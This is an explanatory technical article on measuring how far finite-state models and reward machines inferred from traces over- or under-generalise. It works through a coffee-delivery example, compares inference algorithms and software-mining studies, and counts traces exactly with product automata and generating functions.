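# Measuring how far an inferred finite-state model over-generalises or under-generalises

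## Finite-state models learned from traces and their two kinds of error

A finite-state model describes how a system behaves over time, using a finite set of states and rules for moving between them. Engineers use such models for computer programs and network protocols, and analysts use them for business procedures such as handling an insurance claim. Often nobody has written the model down, so researchers infer it from traces, which are records of what the system did. An inferred model over-generalises if it allows sequences of events that it should rule out, and under-generalises if it rules out sequences that it should allow. Software engineers, process analysts and, more recently, reinforcement learning researchers have all needed ways to measure these two errors.

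### Traces, automata and reward machines

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by giving it a number called the reward. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) explain their ideas with an office laid out as a grid. The agent moves one cell at a time, and some cells hold a coffee machine, the mail, an office, or decorations that break when the agent steps on them. One task is to fetch coffee and take it to the office. Without the mail and the decorations, only three things can happen at a step: the agent reaches the coffee machine (c), reaches the office (o), or does neither (n).

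These three symbols are labels, and a trace is a finite sequence of labels recorded from one run. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give a run of four moves in the same office. The run goes left onto the coffee machine, back right, then down twice into the office. Its trace, which includes the label of the starting cell, is n c n n o.

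A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has a finite set of states, including one start state and some accepting states. Each state has exactly one transition for each label. The DFA processes a trace by beginning in the start state and following the transition for each label in turn. It accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. The set of all traces that a DFA R accepts is its language, written L(R). Two DFAs with the same language are equivalent, even if their states and transitions differ.

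The correct DFA for the coffee task, R, has three states:

| State of R | on c | on o | on n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no coffee yet (start) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: carrying coffee | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2: coffee delivered (accepting) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On the trace n c n n o, R starts in state 0 and moves through 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, so it accepts. On o c, it ends in state 1 and rejects, because the agent visited the office only before getting coffee. R accepts a trace if an o comes after a c, with any number of labels in between.

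A reward machine is the same kind of device with numeric outputs. It reads labels and outputs the reward that the agent receives. For the coffee task, it outputs 1 on the step from state 1 to state 2 and 0 on every other step. The machine needs states because the agent's position does not determine the reward. Arriving at the same office cell gives a reward of 1 if the agent has coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and the machine's state records which is the case. A machine with finitely many states can separate histories by only finitely many regular patterns, so it cannot, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note, keep an unlimited count of visits to a place. For a task that gives a reward only once, accepting a trace is equivalent to rewarding it, but machines that output several different rewards need more careful treatment.

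People infer these machines because writing them by hand is slow and traces are easy to come by. Engineers want behavioural models of programs for generating tests, checking properties automatically and understanding code, but Clun, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Assessment of Model Inference Accuracy using Language Cardinality*, observe that such models rarely exist and soon go out of date when they do. Hospitals, banks and makers of high-end copiers already log their events, and a model inferred from a log can expose the gap that van der Aalst, Rubin and colleagues describe in *Process Mining*, between what an organisation prescribes and what happens in it. Writing reward machines by hand is also laborious and prone to mistakes that lead to unintended robot behaviour, according to Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*,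 and *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that in many situations the reward function cannot be assumed to be known. A newer use is auditing agents built on large language models. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, extracted machines of 7 to 43 states from twelve public collections of such agents' runs and used them to predict an agent's next step and whether it would fail.

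### Two directions of error

Traces mostly show what a system can do and seldom show what it cannot. Bordais and Neider (2025) remark in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* that collecting examples of undesirable behaviour is unrealistic for a system such as a self-driving car. With only positive examples, two useless DFAs always fit the data. One accepts only the recorded traces, and the other has a single state and accepts everything.

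Process miners use different, easily confused names for the same two extremes. They call a model "underfitting" if it allows far more than the log supports, which van der Aalst and colleagues equate with overgeneralization. A model that only replays the log is "overfitting", and it usually under-generalises. In their hospital example, nearly every patient over a period of years follows a sequence of events that no other patient has followed, so a model limited to the recorded sequences will probably reject the next patient's sequence.

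They also describe a log of a thousand cases in which activity A always comes before B. A model that lets A and B run in either order replays all thousand cases, but they argue that it underfits, because such a log would be very unlikely if the order were really free. That inference is sensible but not certain, because whether "B before A" is an error depends on the process, which the log does not fully record. Defining the two errors exactly therefore requires a model that counts as correct.

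Call that reference model R, and call the inferred model H. Assume that both use the same labels. Every possible trace then falls into one of four groups:

| | H accepts | H rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **R accepts** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **R rejects** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

In terms of languages, the true positives are L(R) ∩ L(H), the false positives are the part of L(H) outside L(R), and the false negatives are the part of L(R) outside L(H). H over-generalises if there are any false positives, and it under-generalises if there are any false negatives. Three ratios turn this into degrees. Writing |TP| for the number of true positives in some finite set of traces, and so on for the others:

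- precision = |TP| / (|TP| + |FP|), the share of what H accepts that R also accepts;
- recall = |TP| / (|TP| + |FN|), the share of what R accepts that H also accepts;
- specificity = |TN| / (|TN| + |FP|), the share of what R rejects that H also rejects.

False positives lower precision and specificity, and false negatives lower recall. Accuracy, the share of all traces on which R and H agree, is a simpler measure. But Walkinshaw and Bogdanov, in *Automated Comparison of State-Based Software Models*, question what a reader can learn from an accuracy of 50%. An inferred model could get that score by accepting too much or by rejecting too much.

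Precision and specificity both respond to over-generalisation, but their values can differ widely. Suppose that R accepts 10 traces out of 10,000, and that H accepts those 10 along with 90 others. Specificity is 9,900/9,990, or about 0.99, while precision is 10/100, or 0.1. This gap arises when the correct model rejects nearly every trace, as Walkinshaw and Bogdanov note that models of software tend to do. Published results also use the two names inconsistently. Cho and colleagues report that, on the datasets they tested, their automata reject every randomly generated trace and at least 99.9% of real traces with the order shuffled. They call this precision, but by the definitions above it is specificity, estimated on two particular kinds of wrong trace. It doesn't show what share of the traces those automata accept could come from a real agent.

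### An over-general and an under-general coffee machine

Two faulty versions of R each make only one of the two errors. G accepts any trace that contains an o, so it rewards the agent for reaching the office with or without coffee. S accepts only traces that contain a c immediately followed by an o, so it rewards the agent only when the office is the next cell it visits after the coffee machine.

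Every trace that S accepts has an o directly after a c, and therefore somewhere after a c, so R accepts it too. R also accepts c n o, which S rejects. Every trace that R accepts contains an o, so G accepts it, but G also accepts the one-label trace o, which R rejects. Thus L(S) ⊂ L(R) ⊂ L(G), with both inclusions strict. Relative to R, G therefore has false positives but no false negatives, and S has false negatives but no false positives. Parac and colleagues illustrate the task with the run n c n n o, which is a false negative of S. If S determined the reward, an agent that completed the delivery by that route would receive none.

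Inferred models usually make both kinds of error. Van der Aalst and colleagues criticise existing techniques for producing models in which some parts allow only what the log contains and others allow much more than it supports. In the coffee task, a small machine that accepts whenever an o comes immediately after a c or another o makes both errors. It accepts o o, where the agent never touched the coffee machine, and rejects c n o, a correct delivery. *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions* (2019) defines an extreme case, purely as a reference point, in which a "non-fitting" model accepts every trace except those in the log.

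There are 27 traces of exactly three labels, few enough to sort by hand. R accepts 7 of them and rejects 20.

| Machine | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 7 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.40 |
| S | 6 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Mixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The mixed machine agrees with R on 22 of the 27 traces. Only the separate ratios show that it errs in both directions and that, on traces this short, its larger error is accepting traces that R rejects.

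### Too general is not the same as too small

Models with few states often over-generalise, but size alone is not a reliable measure of over-generalisation. Many inference algorithms shrink a model by merging states, which tends to enlarge the language it accepts. *DeepSynth* (2019) reports that MINT, a state-merging tool, produced automata that were either too big or over-generalised, depending on the settings, when applied to traces from the paper's reinforcement-learning tasks. In extreme cases the automata had a single state.

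The number of states in a model does not determine how much it accepts. R, S and the mixed machine all have three states, and their errors are unrelated to their size. A one-state DFA can be as over-general as possible, by accepting every trace, or as under-general as possible, by rejecting every trace. (In the second case its recall is 0 and its precision is undefined, since it accepts nothing.) Adding states does not rule out over-generalisation either. A machine that accepts everything R accepts, plus any trace that begins n n n o, needs seven states and still over-generalises. Too few states do guarantee some error, since no two-state DFA has the language of R and every two-state model of the coffee task is therefore wrong somewhere. But the state count does not determine whether such a model over-generalises, under-generalises or does both.

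Bordais and Neider build this separation into the learning problem. Among the DFAs with at most n states that accept all the examples, they look for one whose language is minimal, meaning that none of the others accepts only a proper subset of it. If n is small enough, the bound on states excludes the machine that memorises the sample. Minimality excludes the machine that accepts everything whenever another of these DFAs rejects some string.

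How much a faulty transition matters depends on how many traces pass through it, so counting faulty transitions is no better a guide to a model's error than counting states. S and G each change one transition of R. In S, n leads from state 1 back to state 0, as though the agent had dropped its coffee. In G, o leads from state 0 straight to state 2, so states 0 and 1 behave alike and merge. Yet on the three-label traces, G gets twelve wrong and S gets one wrong. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) reports a learner that recovered the reward machine for a basic coffee task exactly, but got one transition wrong in a variant where strong coffee earns a reward of 2 and weak coffee earns 1. In the learned machine, meeting a decoration while carrying strong coffee led to the state for carrying weak coffee.

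### Why the ratios are not yet defined

The table above only covers traces of up to three labels, but the machines also accept longer ones. S accepts c o, c o n, c o n n and so on, so L(S) is infinite, and so are L(R) and L(G), which contain it. The sets of errors are also infinite. G wrongly accepts o, o n, o n n and every longer trace of that form, and S wrongly rejects c n o, c n n o, c n n n o and so on.

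Models learned from traces usually accept infinitely many traces, because any cycle on a path to an accepting state can be repeated without limit, and cycles appear even in models of very small logs. Van der Aalst's *Foundations of Process Discovery* gives an example log of 16 cases with three distinct traces: a b c e, a c b e and a d e. A standard method draws an arrow from one activity to another whenever the second directly follows the first in some case. Because b directly follows c in some cases and c directly follows b in others, the arrows between them form a loop, and the resulting model accepts a b c b c e and longer traces that repeat b c any number of times.

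For languages like these, precision and recall are each one infinite number divided by another. Comparing cardinalities does not help, because L(S), L(R) and L(G) are all countably infinite and so have the same cardinality, even though each lies strictly inside the next. Precision also cannot be defined as the probability that a trace drawn uniformly at random from L(G) belongs to L(R), because, as Clun and colleagues point out, no uniform distribution exists over an infinite set of traces. If each trace had the same positive probability, the total would exceed 1, and if each had probability zero, the total would be zero. Someone has to choose which traces to count or how to weight them, and the choice changes the result. For example, the precision of G is 0 among traces of one label, 1/5 among traces of two and 7/19 among traces of three, and nothing in R or G makes one of those lengths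 the right one.

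## How inference algorithms produce each error

The rule by which an inference algorithm generalises from its traces largely decides whether the model ends up too permissive or too strict.

### Merging states whose futures look alike

Many algorithms begin by building a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct beginning of a recorded trace. Suppose an agent in the coffee task has made three deliveries, with the traces c o, n c o and c n o, and each episode ended at delivery. The tree then has eight states: the start, c, n, c o, c n, n c, n c o and c n o. The three states that complete a trace are accepting, and a label with no transition leads to rejection, so the tree accepts only the three recorded traces. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that such a tree exists for any sample and is no larger than the sample, but does not generalise to new strings.

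An algorithm generalises by merging states. A merged state keeps the transitions of both originals, so the model can accept a trace that joins the start of one recorded trace to the end of another. Under the k-tails rule, which Biermann and Feldman published in 1972, the algorithm lists each state's continuations of at most k labels that end in an accepting state, and merges two states if their lists are identical.

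When k = 1, the start and the state n both have empty lists, because the nearest delivery from either is two labels away. The states c, n c and c n all have the list {o}, and the three accepting states share a list that contains only the empty continuation. Merging states with identical lists reduces the eight states to three. The label n, which led from the start to the state n, now loops on the merged start state. The n that follows c also becomes a loop. The model therefore accepts `n*cn*o`, where a star means any number of repetitions, including none.

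With k = 0, the rule depends only on whether a state is accepting. The five non-accepting states merge into one, c and n both become loops, and the model accepts `{c,n}*o`, which is any run of c's and n's followed by an o. That includes n o, so the model rewards an agent that never touched the coffee machine. With k = 2, the state c separates from n c and c n, because the sample contains both o and n o after c but only o after the other two. The loop after c disappears. With k = 3, the start also separates from n, the last loop disappears, and the model accepts only the recorded traces.

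R accepts 17 traces of at most four labels in which the last label completes the delivery. They give a rough idea of how much each setting gets right:

| k | States | Accepted traces | Correct deliveries accepted, out of 17 | Wrong traces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | `{c,n}*o` | 11 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | `n*cn*o` | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | `n*c`, then at most one n, then o | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | c o, n c o, c n o | 3 | 0 |

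Raising k can split a group of merged states but never joins two groups, so each model accepts a subset of what the previous one accepts. A higher k can therefore remove false positives and add false negatives, but never the reverse. No value of k gives R. For example, the trace o c o, in which the agent walks through the office on its way to the coffee machine, is a correct delivery. Every model in the table rejects it, because nothing follows an o in the sample and merging can only recombine steps that the sample contains. The k = 0 model therefore produces both false positives and false negatives.

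The smallest and largest values of k correspond to the two extremes of process mining. If an analyst counts unfinished runs as valid, every state of the tree is accepting, and k = 0 merges them all into a single state with a loop for each label. Process miners call this a flower model, after the shape of the loops, and it allows the recorded activities in any order. Once k reaches the length of the longest trace, the model only reproduces the log.

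Real traces can also produce both errors at a single setting. *Automatic Mining of Specifications from Invocation Traces and Method Invariants* (Krka, Brun and Medvidovic, 2014) applies a variant of the rule that compares the next k method calls, with k = 2, to traces of a small Java stack. The rule merges two states that happen to share their next two calls, so the model lets a stack with room for elements turn into a stack with no capacity at all after a call that only checks whether it is full. The same model is also too strict, because it requires `top()` to come after `isEmpty()`. The calls always occur in that order in the traces, but the program does not require it.

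### Splitting states until the log's regularities hold

*Leveraging Existing Instrumentation to Automatically Infer Invariant-Constrained Models* (Beschastnikh, Brun and colleagues, 2011) describes Synoptic, a tool that works mainly in the opposite direction. It starts from a model that is too general and splits states only where the log justifies it.

Synoptic begins by mining temporal invariants, which are statements about the order of two kinds of event that hold in every trace of the log. They take three forms: a is always followed by b, a is never followed by b, and a always precedes b. The three coffee deliveries yield ten invariants, counting those that involve an artificial start event. For instance, c always precedes o, and n is never followed by another n.

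Next, Synoptic builds a coarse graph with one node per label and an arrow from a to b wherever b directly follows a in some trace. In the coffee log, n follows the start in one trace and o follows n in another, so the graph allows the path n o. A model checker, which searches a model for violations of a property, finds this path because it breaks the invariant that c always precedes o. Synoptic then follows the path through the recorded traces until none of them matches any further, which happens at n. It removes the path by splitting that node into one for the n that comes directly after the start and another for the n that comes after c.

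The graph still allows n c n o, which breaks the invariant about repeated n's, so Synoptic splits the node for c in the same way. The graph then allows only the three recorded traces. Finally, Synoptic tries to merge nodes with the same label wherever that breaks no invariant, to undo any unnecessary splits, but no merge is possible in this example.

The result under-generalises because one of the invariants held only by chance in a small log. Adding a fourth delivery, `n n c n n o`, removes that invariant. Synoptic then returns `n*cn*o`, the same language that k-tails found with k = 1 from the first three deliveries.

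Beschastnikh and colleagues prove that the procedure always halts, that the final model satisfies every mined invariant, and that it violates every invariant of these three forms that the log violates. The model accepts every trace in the log. Synoptic therefore prevents any false positive that violates a mined invariant, however long the trace. In the coffee task, this rules out every payment without coffee.

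Synoptic cannot prevent errors that its three forms of invariant cannot express. Suppose the office wants two coffees and every recorded delivery is c c o. The mined invariants include "c always precedes o", but none of the three forms can express the requirement for a second c. The coarse graph already satisfies all the invariants, so Synoptic returns it unchanged, even though it accepts c o. Adding more forms of invariant would help in such cases but can make the model less concise. Beschastnikh and colleagues note that with no invariants the output is the coarse graph, and that with every property expressible in linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements about order in time, the output is usually too close to the log to be concise. They describe their three forms as a compromise, so the choice of invariants plays much the same role in Synoptic as k does in k-tails.

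Their running example, an online shop's log, also shows that a surprising path need not be an inference error. The inferred model lets an invalid coupon reduce the price because the shop's program did so. The path is a true positive if R describes the program as it runs, and a false positive if R describes what its developers intended. In their evaluation, a developer of a network-measurement system found a new bug within two minutes of seeing the model, and 3 of 18 student groups found bugs in their own code. These results support the tool's usefulness for debugging but do not estimate either error.

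### The smallest machine that fits

Learners of reward machines often look for the smallest machine that reproduces the recorded rewards. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes this as an Occam's razor strategy. Its algorithm uses a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions has a solution, to check whether any one-state machine fits all the traces, then any two-state machine, and so on until one fits. Finding the smallest machine is NP-hard, so the paper also offers a faster method that builds a prefix tree and merges states as long as the machine still fits the traces. The paper's convergence guarantee does not hold for this faster method.

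The k-tails algorithm keeps two states apart unless their recorded futures match, whereas a search for the smallest machine treats two histories alike unless some trace shows that they must differ. The search therefore adds states only when traces conflict. If the sample contains few failures, there are few conflicts, and little prevents the inferred machine from allowing payments that the real system would refuse.

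The three coffee deliveries contain no such conflict. Every o earns 1 and every c or n earns 0, so the smallest consistent machine has a single state that rewards every o and ignores coffee. If we add one failed episode, n o o, in which the agent visits the office twice without coffee and earns nothing, one state is no longer enough, because o has to earn 1 in some places and 0 in others. In any two-state machine that fits all four episodes, n and o must leave the start state unchanged and only c can lead out of it, so the machine gives no reward without coffee.

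Whether an agent ever meets a failure that reveals a missing requirement depends on its surroundings. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents ISA, which finds small automata by inductive logic programming, a search for logical rules that explain a set of examples. In one office grid from the paper, the agent cannot reach the office without passing the coffee machine. From that grid alone, ISA would learn an automaton that does not require coffee. The paper relates this problem to learning a minimal automaton from positive examples only. To address it, ISA learns from many grids at once, with sets of 50 random grids in the office experiments. The paper acknowledges that random placement makes informative failures more likely but does not guarantee them.

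An agent that keeps exploring can also repair its machine. In *Joint Inference*, whenever the observed reward differs from the current machine's prediction, the algorithm adds the episode to the sample and infers a new machine. An over-general coffee machine should soon be replaced, because an agent trained with it tends to walk straight to the office, where it doesn't receive the predicted reward. The paper proves that the learner almost surely reaches a machine that is correct on every label sequence the environment can produce, given unlimited episodes of sufficient length. For a grid of 108 cells, the proof requires episodes of more than 10³³ steps. The office experiments used episodes of only 1,000 steps, and the faster method still reached the optimal policy within 150,000 training steps.

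However, a trained agent follows near-optimal paths and may stop exploring. Parac and colleagues warn that its traces may then lack the failures and unfinished attempts that a learner needs, so they add two kinds of artificial example. The first kind is the beginnings of completed traces, labelled as incomplete, which they say help prevent overgeneralisation. In the coffee task, these would exclude a machine that gives the reward as soon as the agent has coffee. They would not exclude the one-state machine, because o appears only at the end of c o, n c o and c n o, and the shortened traces leave it out.

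The other kind of example comes from the machine already in use. Parac and colleagues list its paths to success and failure, drop steps from them in every possible way, and label the shortened traces by running the same machine on them. Dropping the coffee from a delivery gives the missing trace o, which is labelled correctly if the machine already requires coffee. Otherwise, the new example repeats the machine's mistake. The technique preserves what the learner once knew but does not supply examples of new failures.

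Some learners rely on pairs of traces rather than single failing traces, and these pairs can be scarce. Shehab and colleagues infer a machine from sequences of environment states, and the core constraints of their SAT problem come from pairs of sequences that must lead to different machine states. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) uses the same kind of constraint and notes that longer sequences can only add such pairs. It also proves that, beyond a sufficient length, the added pairs exclude no further machines.

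Noise instead makes the smallest consistent machine under-generalise. If the same label sequence earns a reward of 0.9 once and 1.1 another time, no deterministic machine fits both. Even when the traces don't contradict each other, *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) observes that the inferred machine tends to become impractically large because it overfits the noise. The inference algorithm treats every chance difference in reward as grounds for keeping two histories separate. The paper's baseline algorithm therefore repeats each trace several times and averages the rewards before inferring a machine, which is only possible if the agent can reproduce a trace on demand.

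Parac and colleagues handle noisy labels by letting the learner leave an example unexplained, at a penalty. The learner minimises the length of its rules plus the penalties, so it ignores an example whenever explaining it would lengthen the rules by more than the penalty. This protects against spurious states. But a rare, genuine failure can look like noise, and if the learner ignores it, the machine over-generalises.

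A learner that has no negative traces can generate its own. Bordais and Neider describe an algorithm that looks for a small model with a minimal language, as *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) also does. The algorithm starts with no negative examples. Whenever it finds a candidate whose language could be smaller, it adds to the negative set a word that shows this and searches again. It adds these words to make the model stricter, without evidence that they are wrong, so it avoids some over-generalisation but risks rejecting correct traces.

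### Which error software miners make in practice

In the experiments on software, the larger error is that inferred models reject behaviour they should accept, although the search for small machines might suggest that they usually accept too much.

Krka and colleagues compared miners on nine Java libraries. They collected traces by running eight open-source applications that use the libraries, and then scored the inferred models against reference models, on traces generated from both. Some of the reference models came from earlier research, and two doctoral students wrote the others after inspecting the code and documentation. One of the miners was plain k-tails. Others used conditions on the program's variables, such as "the stack is not full", which a tool called Daikon infers from the values it observes at run time. (These conditions are also called invariants, but they describe the program's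 data at one moment and not the order of events.)

CONTRACTOR++ builds a model from such conditions alone. Each state stands for a set of methods that the program can call at that point. TEMI also starts from the conditions, then marks which transitions occurred in the traces. Its optimistic version keeps the unobserved transitions, and its pessimistic version deletes them.

Averaged over eight of the nine libraries, 1-tails had a precision of 95% and a recall of 34%, while optimistic TEMI had a precision of 99% and a recall of 75%. Krka and colleagues report these differences as gains of 4% and 41%, meaning percentage points. The average excludes the ninth library because CONTRACTOR++ ran out of memory on it.

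The gain in recall comes from calls that do not change the program's state. A condition on variables shows that such a call leads back to the state it started from, so the program can repeat or reorder it freely. K-tails uses only the sequence of calls, so it treats patterns in how the applications use the library as if the library required them. For a mail library, its models allow only one message before the connection closes, and their recall is 20%. For a library that writes HTML, the reference model does not restrict the order of calls. CONTRACTOR++ returns a flower model, a single state with a loop for every method, and scores 100% on both measures, while K-tails has a recall of 26%.

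Increasing k from 1 to 2 made little difference on average, raising precision from 95% to 98% and lowering recall from 34% to 33%. Precision rose much more on some libraries, from 64% to 83% on the stack and from 61% to 96% on a file-transfer library. Krka and colleagues left out larger values of k because those values lowered recall without a notable gain in precision.

In a further experiment, Krka and colleagues deleted a random 20% of the miner's conditions on variables. On average, the precision of optimistic TEMI fell from 99% to 89%, and its recall rose from 76% to 83%. (These averages cover a slightly different set of libraries.) The pessimistic version stayed at 99% precision and 67% recall, since it keeps only transitions that the traces confirm. All recall figures in this study are probably too high, because the researchers removed from the reference models every method that the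 applications never called.

*Synergizing Specification Miners through Model Fissions and Fusions* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2015) presents SpecForge, a tool built on top of these miners to separate the reliable parts of their models from the rest. SpecForge runs seven miners on the same traces and breaks each resulting model into simple ordering constraints. These can take six forms, including Synoptic's three and versions that apply to immediately adjacent events. By default, SpecForge keeps only the constraints that all seven models satisfy and builds an automaton that accepts every trace obeying them. On 13 Java library classes, it averaged 90.57% precision and 54.58% recall.

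| Miner | Precision, Krka and colleagues | Recall | Precision, Le and colleagues | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-tails | 95% | 34% | 92% | 17% |
| 2-tails | 98% | 33% | 94% | 14% |
| CONTRACTOR++ | 97% | 75% | 96% | 49% |
| Optimistic TEMI | 99% | 75% | 95% | 48% |
| Pessimistic TEMI | 99% | 65% | 98% | 32% |
| SpecForge | – | – | 91% | 55% |

SpecForge has about five points more recall than CONTRACTOR++ and about five points less precision. Le and colleagues count this as an improvement because they rank miners by the harmonic mean of the two, which is more sensitive to the lower one. Someone more concerned about false positives than false negatives could rank the two miners differently.

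The variations on SpecForge are more informative than the ranking. If SpecForge keeps every constraint that any of the seven models satisfies, recall drops to 10%, because each miner contributes its own accidental rules. If it stops using constraints of the form "b must come before a", such as the one that stops a coffee machine from paying before the agent has coffee, precision falls from 91% to 15% and recall does not change. At least for these classes, this kind of ordering rule prevents most of the over-generalisation.

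Both studies found that all these miners under-generalise much more than they over-generalise, but by different amounts. For optimistic TEMI on Java's `Socket` class, Krka and colleagues measured a recall of 67%, and Le and colleagues measured 0.22%. Krka and colleagues ran two applications that use the class, and Le and colleagues used traces from only one of them. Le and colleagues also corrected some of the reference models and used a different procedure to generate the traces for scoring, and they attribute the differences in the results to that procedure.

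## Exact precision and recall by counting traces of each length

Scores estimated from generated traces, like those in the two software studies, depend on how the researchers generate the traces. Clun and colleagues instead count exactly how many traces of a given length are true positives, false positives and false negatives, and calculate precision and recall from those counts.

With finitely many labels, there are only finitely many traces of each length, so ratios that are undefined for whole languages become well defined. Each ratio has two versions. Precision at length exactly n considers only the traces of n labels that H accepts, and gives the share of them that R also accepts. Precision up to length n considers all the traces of at most n labels that H accepts. Recall has the same two versions. (Precision is undefined at lengths where H accepts nothing, and recall is undefined where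 R accepts nothing.)

### Running two models in parallel

Sorting traces one at a time soon becomes impractical. The coffee task has 27 traces of three labels but 59,049 of ten. A product automaton avoids the sorting by running R and H side by side on the same trace. Each of its states pairs a state of R with a state of H, and each label updates both. The University of Illinois' *Combining DFAs and Regular Languages* credits the construction to Moore in 1956.

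The choice of accepting pairs determines which language the product accepts. It accepts exactly the true positives if the accepting pairs are those in which both models accept, the false positives if they are those in which H accepts and R rejects, and the false negatives if they are those in which R accepts and H rejects.

For R and the over-general coffee machine G, write a for G's state before any visit to the office and b for its state afterwards. The product has five states that a trace can reach:

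| Pair | What has happened | on c | on o | on n | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0a (start) | no coffee, no office | 1a | 0b | 0a | TN |
| 1a | coffee, no office yet | 1a | 2b | 1a | TN |
| 0b | office, no coffee | 1b | 0b | 0b | FP |
| 1b | office first, then coffee | 1b | 2b | 1b | FP |
| 2b | coffee delivered | 2b | 2b | 2b | TP |

The sixth pair, 2a, would mean that the agent had delivered coffee without visiting the office. No trace reaches this pair. Because 2a is the only pair in which R accepts and G rejects, we can conclude without counting traces that G has no false negatives of any length.

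The construction requires both models to be deterministic. Merging states can produce a nondeterministic automaton, in which a state can have several transitions for the same label, so one trace can have several runs. Finding false positives involves finding traces that R rejects, which for a DFA only requires swapping accepting and non-accepting states. The swap fails for a nondeterministic automaton (lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich, TUM, 2014), because a trace with one accepting run and one rejecting run would count as accepted both before and after the swap. Converting the automaton to a DFA first solves this, but in the worst case the number of states grows exponentially.

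### Counting by steps and by matrix powers

To count the traces in each group, start with one trace of length zero in the start state and work forwards one label at a time. The number of traces that end in a state at length n + 1 is the sum, over all states, of the number that end there at length n times the number of labels that lead from that state to the new one. For R and G this gives:

| Length | 0a | 1a | 0b | 1b | 2b | False positives | True positives |
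|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 17 | 33 | 32 | 33 |

The 33 in the last row comes from extending the traces of length three. Of these, 7 are in 1a and 5 are in 1b, and each can reach 2b only by the label o. Another 7 are already in 2b and stay there whichever of the three labels comes next, so the total is 7 + 5 + (7 × 3) = 33. G's precision at length four is therefore 33/(33 + 32), or 0.51.

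Bordais and Neider state this rule as a lemma and note that it fails for nondeterministic automata, where it would count runs instead of traces. The counts can grow exponentially with trace length, but the computation does not, because each step updates only one number per state.

Matrix multiplication gives a shortcut for long traces. Write the number of labels leading from each state to each other state in a table, which for R alone is:

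| | to 0 | to 1 | to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **from 0** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **from 1** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **from 2** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If A is this matrix, the entry of Aⁿ in row i and column j is the number of traces of n labels that lead from state i to state j. The first row of A² is 4, 4, 1, so of the nine traces of two labels, four leave R in state 0, four leave it in state 1 and one completes the delivery. Squaring A² gives A⁴, whose first row is 16, 32, 33, with the same 33 as before. Repeated squaring gives A¹⁰⁰⁰ in 14 multiplications. *Regular Language Distance and Entropy* (Parker, Yancey and Yancey, 2016) uses the same matrix powers to measure the distance between two languages. The ratios for all traces up to length n use the sums of the counts for lengths 0 to n.

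### Generating functions and recurrences

A generating function gives the counts for all trace lengths in one formula, whereas matrix powers give them one length at a time. It is a power series in z where the coefficient of zⁿ is the number of accepted traces of length n, so multiplying by z corresponds to adding one label to a trace.

Each state of R has its own series, and the transitions relate the series to each other. A trace that ends in state 0 is either the empty trace or a trace already in state 0 followed by o or n. The series for state 0 therefore satisfies Z₀ = 1 + 2z·Z₀. Reading the other two states off the table in the same way gives:

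- Z₀ = 1 + 2z·Z₀, so Z₀ = 1/(1 − 2z);
- Z₁ = z·Z₀ + 2z·Z₁, so Z₁ = z/(1 − 2z)²;
- Z₂ = z·Z₁ + 3z·Z₂, so Z₂ = z²/((1 − 3z)(1 − 2z)²).

State 2 is the accepting state, so Z₂ is the generating function of R. Its denominator multiplies out to 1 − 7z + 16z² − 12z³, and those coefficients give a recurrence. If r(n) is the number of traces of length n that R accepts, then for n of at least 3

r(n) = 7r(n − 1) − 16r(n − 2) + 12r(n − 3).

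Starting from r(0) = 0, r(1) = 0 and r(2) = 1, this gives 7, 33, 131, 473 and so on. Splitting Z₂ into partial fractions gives the closed formula r(n) = 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ − n·2ⁿ⁻¹. The 3ⁿ comes from the factor 1 − 3z, and the other two terms come from the repeated factor 1 − 2z. G rejects only the 2ⁿ traces of length n made up entirely of c's and n's, so it accepts 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ.

The under-general machine S accepts a trace if it contains a c immediately followed by an o. Its generating function is z²/((1 − 3z)(1 − 3z + z²)), and the counts are 1, 6, 26, 99, 352 from length two onwards. Gottfried (2011) derives these counts directly in *A186314*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, by considering strings that contain a given pair of symbols. An accepted trace of n labels is either an accepted trace of n − 1 labels followed by any label, or a rejected trace of n − 2 labels followed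 by c o. The number of accepted traces of length n is therefore s(n) = 3s(n − 1) + (3ⁿ⁻² − s(n − 2)).

Finding the errors requires the product of R and H, because machines that accept different traces can have the same totals. *A066810* (Sloane, 2002) lists the same numbers as r(n), and a comment there identifies them as the number of strings over three symbols that contain one particular symbol at least twice. So a machine that rewards the agent for visiting the coffee machine twice, and ignores the office, accepts exactly as many traces as R at every length. At length two, it accepts only c c and R accepts only c o, so its precision and recall are both zero. The totals match because each machine has two stages, and exactly one of the three labels advances it at each stage.

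### Why the coffee curves move with length

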